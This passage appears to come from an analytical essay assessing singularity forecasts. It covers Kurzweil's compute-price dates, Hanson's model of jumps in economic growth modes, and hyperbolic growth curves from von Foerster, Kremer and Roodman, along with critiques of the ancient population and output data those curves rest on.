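AI developers have since largely avoided this dispute by training large models on text and other data, with little help from brain scans. This approach is closest to Allen's option of building from scratch. Kurzweil had allowed for it too. In 2001 he expected that by the 2010s computers would read and model documents on their own, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. So the complexity brake may well apply to brain science without having held back AI. Kurzweil, however, based his main argument for software by 2029 on a route that developers did not take.

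### The definition behind 2045

AI Impacts reconstructs the later date from the 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then provide 10^26 calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together. He does not call this the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

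The factor of a billion is the number of thousand-dollar purchases in a trillion dollars. AI Impacts finds the threshold arbitrary because it is unclear why machines equal to all of humanity would not already be disruptive in the early 2030s. It suggests that the factor might make sense as an upper bound.

The date also depends on very fast growth. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings. For these to happen between about 2032 and 2045, the price of computing would have to halve about every five months. At one doubling a year, the rate Kurzweil usually gives, computing would reach the threshold in about 2062.

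### Why an exponential has no special date

The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised a mathematical objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. A graph of exponential growth on ordinary axes looks flat for most of its length and nearly vertical at the end, but the steep part is always wherever the graph stops. If somebody extends the graph by ten years and redraws it, the part that looked vertical looks flat, and the new end looks vertical. By the same reasoning, somebody who drew such a graph in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. The position of the "knee of the curve", which Kurzweil said in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach, also depends on the scale of the axes.

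In his reply, Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and said that he had never meant a point of infinite growth. Like Vinge, he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole. But he argued that the level a curve has reached still matters. The early Internet's growth from 10,000 computers to 80,000 interested only a few thousand scientists. Its later growth from 10 million to 80 million was the same in percentage terms but had far greater consequences.

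This answer is good but incomplete. A date also requires a threshold for the curve to reach, as Kurzweil's own parable of the lily pads shows. The pads double every few days, and in seven doublings they go from covering less than 1 per cent of a lake to covering all of it. No point on the curve is special in itself, but the size of the lake sets a threshold. The capacity of a human brain provides a comparable, though less precise, threshold for the 2029 forecast, but none is known at a billion times all human intelligence.

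### Milestones in the history of life

Kurzweil also argues from a chart of major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. For each event, he plots the time until the next one against how long ago it happened, both on logarithmic scales. The gaps shrink from two billion years to 14 years, and the points lie close to a straight line.

Kelly reports that the blogger Kevin Drum extended this line to the present and found that it put the singularity at "now". Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the time axis is logarithmic, and said that such charts were meant only to show that there had been acceleration. The charts therefore cannot support any particular date.

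They are also weak evidence of acceleration. A list of events that happened 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years ago has gaps of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Anyone, in any century, who knows the recent past in more detail than the distant past will tend to draw up a list like this.

Kurzweil replies that his choice of events makes no difference. He combined 15 lists of major events, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had produced by merging such lists also showed it. But the compilers all looked back from roughly the same date, and combining their lists removes individual quirks but not a shared preference for recent events.

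Modis himself rejects the conclusion. In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, he argued that natural growth that looks exponential turns out to follow an S-curve, and that the rate of change would soon begin to fall. If the milestones really followed an exponential, he observed, 2025 alone would bring more of them than the whole twentieth century. That is hard to argue, even after a busy year in AI. Kurzweil would reply that new S-curves take over from old ones, so he and Modis differ on whether the sequence as a whole has a ceiling. The physicist Jonathan Huebner, whom Scientific American mentions, counted innovation differently and put its peak in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

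### What the 2024 sequel changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps both dates and writes that the world is on schedule, but he changes what happens in 2045. In 2005 he described the singularity as the year in which new machines would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence. In the sequel he describes it as a merger, in which nanotechnology connects people's brains to virtual neurons in the cloud and gives them millions of times the computing power they were born with. The price of computing alone is not enough to predict when this will happen, because the merger also requires a connection to the brain that engineers have not yet invented.

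Kurzweil also now describes the price trend since 1939 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Over 18 years, that is one doubling every 16 months. His 2001 formula implied a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period, so the actual gain was about a twentieth of the forecast. If the last 30 doublings in his old calculation for 2045 take 16 months each, and the rest of the calculation is right, the threshold moves to the early 2070s.

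### How the forecasts have fared

By his own grading, Kurzweil claims that 86 per cent of 147 predictions made since the 1990s were accurate. Such a score depends on who decides what counts as accurate. For example, a passage in *Accelerating Intelligence* predicted both very fast wireless Internet everywhere and displays written directly onto the retina for 2009. A generous grader could call it half right. The table compares some of his dated forecasts with what happened. It covers only a selection, so it can't provide an overall accuracy rate to compare with his.

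| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina and replace visible computers | 2009 | Did not happen |
| Supercomputers reach 10^16 calculations per second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Drugs that block a fat-storage gene let people eat freely without gaining weight | 2008 to 2013 | No such drug reached the market |
| Computers read documents and model what they have read | 2010s | Language models came close by 2020, though people dispute how far they understand |
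| Biotechnology overcomes most major diseases | 2010s | Did not happen |
| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | 2020 | Missed; about 5 × 10^14 in 2023, if his formula was right about 2005 |
| Scientists have effective models of all regions of the brain | Mid-2020s | Did not happen |

Kurzweil's forecasts were most accurate for computing, where he was off by a few years. His forecasts for medicine and brain science were much less accurate, and progress in those fields depends on experiments and clinical trials as well as cheap computing.

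The forecast for 2029 is still open, and how bold it looks depends on what Kurzweil means. In July 2026, the combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. A machine that passes a Turing test in 2029 would fall between those dates. But in a remark quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil said that AI would by then "do everything that any human being can do". In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median date of 2050, assuming such AI arrives this century. The institute has also said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

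## Hanson's case for another jump in the growth rate

Hanson looks for breaks in the curve, whereas Kurzweil had to add a threshold to a smooth curve to get a date. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that farming and industry each began with a singularity, by which he means an overwhelming departure from earlier trends.

### Three eras and two jumps

Hanson's three growth modes are the eras of hunting, farming and industry. He measures growth in the hunting era by population, which rose from about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago to about four million people when farming began. That 400-fold increase is nearly nine doublings, or one roughly every quarter of a million years.

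| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Both jumps were quick compared with growth in the era before. Farming took over within a few millennia, while the hunting economy had taken a quarter of a million years to double. Industry took over in a few centuries, less time than the farming economy had needed to double.

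Fire, writing and computers do not appear in the table. Hanson's reason is that a product such as a tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement in one part improves the whole only slightly. Across the world economy, many small improvements average out to steady growth. He finds that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003. An innovation that changes the growth rate must therefore be extremely rare. The figures for the early eras are rough, and other modellers fit a single accelerating curve to much the same data.

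### From past jumps to a forecast

The last two jumps sped up growth by factors of 60 and 250. If the next jump is as large as one of those, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to three months or about three weeks. Hanson's article gives a shorter range, saying that the economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

Hanson doesn't explain the difference, but his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) passed on to a mailing list in *Robin Hanson*, suggests a likely cause. In it, Hanson says industry has not yet reached full speed and its real doubling time is about six years. Dividing six years by 250 gives about nine days, and dividing it by 60 gives about 37 days, which is close to the range of a week to a month.

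If this is what he did, he mixed two measures of industry's doubling time. The factor of 60 comes from dividing farming's doubling time of 900 years by 15 years. Dividing by six years instead gives a factor of 150. Using the 15-year figure throughout gives a next doubling time of three weeks to three months, and using the six-year figure throughout gives nine to 15 days.

Hanson dates the jump in two ways. If the industrial era lasts for about as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the jump is already overdue. If it lasts for 16 doublings, the number by which animal brains grew before humans appeared, he expects the jump by around 2075. This date also seems to assume that industrial growth will speed up, because six more doublings of 15 years each, counted from 2008, would last until 2098.

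In the 2004 essay, Hanson sketched a jump as gradual as the industrial revolution, in which the world economy grows by 6 per cent in 2040 and 8 per cent in 2042, just enough for people to notice. Growth then reaches 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044, 150 per cent in 2045 and 500 per cent in 2046. Anyone who waited for clear evidence would have only a few years to prepare.

The new era might also be short. At one doubling a month, ten doublings take less than a year. In his blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson expects something else to change after a year or so.

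### Fitting the eras to the data

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000) gives the statistical basis for these figures. He used 54 estimates of world product covering two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad DeLong, who derived the older ones from population.

Hanson first modelled world product as a sum of exponentials, one for each mode. A faster mode starts out too small to notice and eventually outgrows the rest. He needed four terms for a good fit, with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era. It seemed to be needed only because a simple sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

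He therefore tried a formula that can make each transition sharp or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. When a is very large, the economy switches to the faster mode almost at once, and when a is close to zero, it switches very slowly. With three modes, the average error was 1.7 per cent. The best value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but only 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson suggests that industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farms.

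| | Sum of four exponentials | Three modes with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time of the unexplained term | 58 years | – |
| Doubling time of industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubling time after the next jump | About three weeks to four years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Next jump, if industry grows as much as an earlier mode of world product did | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 1976 or 1996 |
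| Next jump, if industry grows as much as animal brains did | 2162 | 2072 |

Hanson prefers the second model and calls its estimate of the next doubling time "remarkably precise", but the precision depends on choosing that model. The first model fits almost equally well and treats the industrial revolution as two smaller jumps in the growth rate, by factors of about 15 and four. If the next jump were like one of those, the economy would double every one to four years. In an online discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman complained that Hanson, like most others in this field, had not systematically measured how well his models fit.

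Hanson also checked what the models would have predicted from data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the next century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it dated the dominance of industry to around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. The test was easier than forecasting a new jump, since industry had been under way for more than a century by 1900.

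Hanson's preferred model implies average growth of about 5.4 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, enough to multiply world product by 2.7, but on Open Philanthropy's figures world product only doubled. The world economy has not been moving towards a six-year doubling time, which counts against the shortest forecasts for the next era.

Hanson's forecast changed considerably as he worked on it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000, he thought the doubling time could be as short as two weeks. In the abstract of the final version, from December 2000, he is more cautious, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

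### The argument from savings

Earlier in 1998, Hanson had reached a different conclusion by a different method. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) explains growth by the supply of and demand for investment. Technology determines how many worthwhile projects there are, and human impatience determines how much people will save to fund them. People who expect to be much richer later will save only if the return is high.

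With his standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, his equations reduce to

g + n = k(p − n)/(1 − k)

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, n is population growth and p is the rate at which people discount the future. The savings ratio k is the share of capital that people use to make more capital, divided by the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. Hanson prints the right-hand side as g alone, but his table shows that it equals total growth. For 1995 he puts n at 1.4 per cent, p at 3 per cent and k at 0.68, which gives total growth of 3.4 per cent. If k rose to 0.9, growth would be 14 per cent, and at 0.99 it would be 158 per cent, rising without limit as k approaches 1.

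In this model, the economy has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, better technology mainly leads people to save more, and returns hardly rise. Better technology raises returns and growth dramatically only when k gets close to 1.

A few brilliant inventions would not be enough to cause the jump in growth. Investors race to be first, so they start a promising project as soon as it offers an ordinary return and give up the extra profit they could have made by waiting. Hanson's example is the contest to supply the dominant operating system for personal computers. To speed up growth, a technology has to improve even the worst project that anyone funds, so it must be useful almost everywhere. It also has to get past bottlenecks. Free electricity would make little difference at first, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery.

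Hanson estimated that k had risen from 0.13 in 1750 to 0.34 in 1825, 0.50 in 1905 and 0.68 in 1995. If the trend continued, k would reach 1 around 2150. He calculated these ratios from growth rates rather than observing them directly, so his date extrapolates the acceleration in growth since 1750. That acceleration has since stalled. With population growth of about 1.2 per cent a year, the same method gives a k of about 0.67 for 2000 to 2019, no higher than in 1995.

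In this essay Hanson thought it unlikely that any single technology could quickly move the economy into very fast growth. By March 2000 he expected a dramatic jump within a century, and he seems to have chosen the title *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* with this change of view in mind. Finney asked how he could reconcile the two positions. The best answer in Hanson's later work is that one kind of technology might be broad enough to cause such a jump.

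### Why the next jump would have to replace labour

Hanson looks for the cause of another jump among the things the economy spends most on. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small share of the economy. Even a revolution in nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of the American economy in 2008. Wages, by contrast, are about two-thirds of income. He concludes that only a technology that replaces or dramatically improves human labour could have a large enough effect.

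Machines have been replacing workers for centuries without a jump in the growth rate. To explain why the future might differ, Hanson imagines all tasks as a landscape. The tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and the tasks that machines do best are under the sea. As machines become cheaper or more capable, the sea rises. Workers lose the newly flooded tasks, but those still above water can become more valuable. For example, mass production of cars hurt saddle makers but raised the pay of machinists and designers.

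So far, machines have taken over a fairly narrow range of human jobs at a time. But if many of the remaining jobs are about equally hard to automate, a small further improvement in machines could let them take over all of those jobs. Hanson expects this if the cheapest intelligent machines are whole brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so they would become competitive at most tasks at about the same time.

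Growth would then speed up for three reasons:

1. Factories could produce machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. Hanson thinks this alone could easily double or quadruple growth rates.
2. The cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows, so the cost of new workers would fall at that faster rate.
3. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would improve faster than before.

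In a simple model, growth speeds up if machines can replace workers. Suppose labour receives two-thirds of income and the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is 1. If equipment doubles and the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 per cent. If machine workers double along with the equipment, output doubles, and the economy can invest twice as much in the next round. Economists call this an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. Hanson observes that factories can often produce new capital equal to their own value within a few weeks or months. He argues that if machines could also replace almost all workers, the whole economy could double about every month.

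Hanson's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and he doubts that feedback from intelligence to better design would cause a jump by itself. People can imagine millions of feedback loops, but by his count no more than about five have ever transformed the growth rate.

Machine workers would remove only the labour bottleneck. Hanson's 1998 list of bottlenecks also included land, raw materials, energy and regulatory approval. He later answered that people spend only a small part of their budgets on land and energy. But those budgets reflect scarce labour, and the share could rise if labour became abundant. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he accepts that such fast change would quickly conflict with existing laws, and he expects the new economy to grow first in places that can change their laws quickly.

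### Inference from two or three cases

Hanson's forecast depends on two jumps in the growth rate during human history and a third in the shift from animal brains to human hunters. He concedes that brain size is not obviously a measure of world product.

Hanson's method seems more useful for predicting the size of a jump than its timing. A forecaster in 1700 who knew the figures for brains, hunting and farming, but nothing of industry, would have seen earlier speed-ups of about 160 and 240 times and predicted that the economy would double every four to six years in the next era. The actual figure has been about 15 years, so the forecast would have been fairly good for such a strange prediction. But if the forecaster had assumed that farming would last as many doublings as hunting, the predicted start of the industrial era would have been about 1,200 years too late, and if as many as brain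 growth, more than 7,000 years too late.

The cases also come from a biased sample. Every completed era on the list gave way to a faster one, but if growth had hit a permanent limit during the farming era, there would be no economists in an industrial era to draw up the list. Past jumps show that faster growth was possible from lower levels, but they are much weaker evidence that it is possible from today's level.

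Hanson has also changed which eras he counts before humans. In 2004 he began with the expansion of the universe, which he said was about 300 times slower than brain growth. In his later post on factories he began with genomes, which doubled about every half billion years, while brains doubled about every 30 million. That speed-up of about 17 times is well below his usual range. A jump of that size today would give a doubling time of almost 11 months.

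In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked for archaeological evidence to support his model. The model implies that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was fully established, without a separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan had many features of later villages. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit a single smooth acceleration just as well as a series of modes. A reader of the post objected that "within a century or so" was not much of a prediction, because most people would be dead before anyone could check it.

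The post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concludes that there is less reason to expect a future explosion of growth than people might suppose, though it still treats the industrial revolution as a plausible example of an abrupt change of phase. This seems a fair reading of Hanson's evidence too. The historical record gives good reason not to dismiss another jump, but it is not enough to predict the new doubling time to within a week or the date of the jump to within a century.

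### Hanson on timing and current AI

Hanson expects much slower progress in AI than his talk of an overdue jump suggests. In 2004 he thought ordinary AI software might take centuries to match people at almost all tasks, but that brain emulation was likely to succeed within about half a century. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries.

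Hanson still favored brain emulation after language models became prominent. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, he called emulation "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. AI has advanced a great deal since, almost entirely through trained models, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

His slow forecast depends partly on the measure he uses. In the April 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu say Hanson extrapolates the share of the economy that AI has automated. Because that share is very small, the trend takes centuries to reach full automation. They reject this approach and instead ask how many core abilities AI systems still lack, and how quickly developers have supplied such abilities over the past 10 or 15 years.

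Hanson's long timeline is hard to reconcile with his history of growth. If human-level machines are two centuries away and world product keeps doubling every 15 years, the industrial era will last about 24 doublings, far more than any earlier era on his list. Either something other than AI will cause the next jump, or the number of doublings is a poor guide to when it will come. His image of the rising sea also gives a reason to distrust the automated share as a measure. In that image, most jobs sit on a plateau, so the share could stay small until shortly before machines are able to do most jobs.

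## Growth curves that reach infinity at a date

Hanson sees separate eras, but other modellers fit a single curve to the whole record, on which growth speeds up continuously and becomes infinite at a particular date. The best-known date is still Friday 13 November 2026, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot gave for world population. In October 2026, a month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues noted that world population was still finite. Their paper, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, applies similar mathematics to software.

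### The population formula of 1960

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that a human population's growth rate might rise with its size, because people communicate and a larger population can cooperate on a larger scale against natural hazards. Biologists often assume instead that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their number levels off.

They tested this idea on 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

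N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before the infinity. The typical error was 7 per cent, and the authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years. They joked that people would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
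|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms put population ahead even in 1994, halfway to the date, but by present estimates it was about level with the prediction by then. *End of the world in 2026?* dates population's visible departure from the curve to around 2000.

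The population growth rate fell below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s, about 20 years before the population itself fell below the formula's figure. The actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, above the formula's 1.7 per cent for that year, and has since halved. The formula implies that it should have reached 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020.

Growth slowed because families had fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had written that stopping population growth would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

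The formula's date is also less certain than its margin of 5.5 years suggests. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a curve with an exponent of 1.17 that reaches infinity around 2100 fits reasonably well too.

### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that this kind of curve comes from a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people.

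The first step depends on ideas being usable by any number of people at once. Two villages can use the same method of ploughing, even though they cannot both farm the same field. A larger population makes more discoveries, and each discovery can benefit everybody. The last step comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that when food becomes more plentiful, people raise more children until income per person falls back to subsistence.

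In a simple version of the model, output is A × P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed. If income per person stays at subsistence, population must grow by 1/(1 − α) per cent whenever technology improves by 1 per cent. With α at two-thirds, that is 3 per cent. Now suppose that the rate at which technology improves is proportional to the number of people, so that it equals cP for some constant c. Then

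growth rate of population = cP/(1 − α)

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate (an elasticity of 1), so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated the elasticity at 1.22. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. His theory predicts this order, but there are few regions to compare, and they differed in many ways besides population, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

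Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined the theory in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, thinks it leaves out too much. Taken literally, he says, it could imply that hunter-gatherers as numerous as today's population would soon innovate faster than modern societies do, though he admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman answers that economists' idea of technology includes institutions and culture, which may also improve faster when more societies try different arrangements. This broad definition makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

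### How the loop broke

Kremer's loop works only if higher output leads to more people, but since the 1960s, rising incomes have gone with smaller families in most of the world. Roodman favours the explanation that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each.

The break may explain why growth in the richest countries has been steady for so long. If each doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain twice as hard to find, the number of researchers must double each time technology does to keep progress at the same pace. Technology then grows at a constant rate if the research workforce does, and accelerates if higher output also makes the workforce grow faster. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* uses this reasoning to argue that it is unsurprising that the growth rate has not risen since 1880. *Could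 Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) likewise argues that growth theory and the fall in births together explain both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in income per person at the frontier.

This account does not easily explain why American income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent a year while population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. A common explanation is that the research workforce kept growing because a rising share of people did research, but that share cannot rise for ever.

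Machines that can do research would restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers, because an economy could turn output directly into more of these machines. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019). Companies can buy more computers as they get richer, even if richer parents choose to have fewer children. The argument requires machines that can replace human researchers at nearly every step, since otherwise the number of people would still limit the pace.

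### Johansen and Sornette's change of regime

In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves of this kind to world population and to DeLong's estimates of world product. They placed the infinity at about 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, as when water starts to boil.

Their interpretation is more cautious than a forecast of endless growth, but it is also harder to refute, because almost any break in the trend would count as a change of regime. Roodman complains that most papers of this type do not describe their methods precisely and apparently do not calculate standard errors, which makes their margins of error hard to judge.

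### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman wanted a model that allowed for wars, plagues and lucky inventions. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of world product = s × Y^B + δ + a random shock

Here Y is world product, and s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productive that investment is. B is the elasticity of growth with respect to the level of Y, and δ covers gains and losses that do not depend on the economy's size, such as lost knowledge. Shocks arrive continuously and affect everything that follows, so an early plague can delay industrialization by centuries. Roodman adapted the mathematics from option pricing.

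His preferred data, which run from 10,000 BC to 2019, give a B of 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent, less than in Kremer's model but still enough for the curve to reach infinity. The median date is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. The range is calculated on the assumption that the equation has the right form. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* calculates a 50 per cent chance that world product will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043.

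Different data give quite different dates:

| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| World product from 10,000 BC to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| World product from 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World product from 1 million BC, annual figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series from 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
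| World population from 10,000 BC | 2175 |

DeLong's series gives a date that has already passed. The preferred series gave 2031 on data up to 2000 and 2047 on data up to 2019. The date moved 16 years later because growth between 2000 and 2019 was slower than the curve predicted.

Growth has been too slow since then as well. Roodman also drew a smooth curve through the data that reaches infinity in 2047. It implies growth of about 6 per cent a year in 2019 and 8 per cent in 2025, which would have enlarged the world economy by more than half over those six years. World product actually grew by roughly a fifth. The pandemic accounts for part of the gap, but even before it, growth was only about half what the curve implies.

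Roodman reads the infinity as a sign of instability. He points out that his model assumes innovations spread instantly, people never change how much they invest, and production needs no energy or natural resources. When he ran a simulation with several inputs and included resources that economic activity depletes, output exploded and then fell to almost nothing. He concludes that a conventional forecast of 2.5 per cent growth or less this century underestimates the chance of an extreme outcome in either direction.

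Roodman's theoretical argument does not depend on his ancient data. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output doubles, and if technology doubles too, output quadruples. The economy can then invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. Robert Solow's standard model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

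Roodman therefore argues that steady growth is what needs a special explanation. The fall in births might provide one, since population is then no longer an input that rises with output. He tries to allow for this by having better technology shift investment from population to skills, and his simulated economy still explodes. That substitution has probably worked for some decades, but schooling takes years of a person's life, so it cannot keep doubling.

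### How scholars made the ancient figures

All these fits, including Hanson's, depend on numbers that nobody recorded at the time. The chart in *1960* shows the economy's doubling time falling along an almost straight line towards zero in the early twenty-first century. Most of the early points on such a chart are estimates based on other estimates, although it looks like thousands of years of measurements.

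For population before 1900, Kremer and Roodman rely mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Some of its ancient figures draw on Roman and Chinese censuses, and others on judgements about how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Open Philanthropy quotes McEvedy and Jones on the earlier periods: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often". Published series rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

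Researchers usually estimate populations before about 10,000 BC by multiplying the area people lived in by a guessed density. The figure of a million people 300,000 years ago, for instance, comes from 85 million square kilometres at 0.012 people per square kilometre. Roodman found what looks like a serious error in another estimate, which Hanson had used. Its stated area and density give 9.65 million people, but the published figure is 0.5 million.

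Hanson's population figure for two million years ago may be too low. It comes from genetic evidence about the number of people's direct ancestors, and many more humans may have been alive then without leaving descendants today. If the true population was ten times as large, the hunting era had about five doublings instead of nearly nine, and its doubling time was about 375,000 years instead of 250,000.

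Estimates of income per person rely even more on assumptions. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. For 10,000 BC and earlier, Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year, and he fills most of the gaps by assuming that income rises with population. So for the first 10,000 years of his preferred series, the world product figures add almost no information to the population figures. The method goes wrong in places. Historians think that European incomes rose after the Black Death, but in this series income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400.

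DeLong instead inferred earlier incomes from the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Between the years 1 and 1000, income per person rises from $404 to $494 by DeLong's method but falls from $467 to $453 on Maddison's figures. DeLong also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for new and better goods. This adjustment makes the industrial take-off look steeper, and Hanson's fits include it. Roodman leaves it out because goods improved before 1800 too, by an amount he cannot estimate.

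A database made for climate research puts the uncertainty in population figures at 1 per cent for 2000, 5 per cent for 1900, 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. When he lowered or raised the whole series in line with these errors, the date moved only to 2050 or 2043. The date is therefore robust to errors that all run in one direction, but this test doesn't cover the case where some ancient figures are too high and others too low, which would matter more for the shape of the curve.

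Garfinkel concluded that Kremer's population figures for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological records, including counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, which researchers use as a proxy for population. A long hyperbolic trend fit the best-grounded of these data sets slightly worse than the alternatives did. But he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

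### One curve, several steps or one take-off

There are three competing accounts of the historical growth record. In the hyperbolic account, growth sped up throughout, with random interruptions. In Hanson's account, the growth rate held steady within each era and jumped between eras. In the third, growth followed no particular trend before industry, and the industrial revolution was a single change from one kind of economy to another.

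They differ most about the years between the start of farming and about 1500, where the data are worst. A calculation by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion of Garfinkel's post, shows that an error of a factor of two in the population estimate for the Roman era could create or remove the trend of accelerating growth. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. The actual increase was far smaller, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same reasoning gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible without any acceleration.

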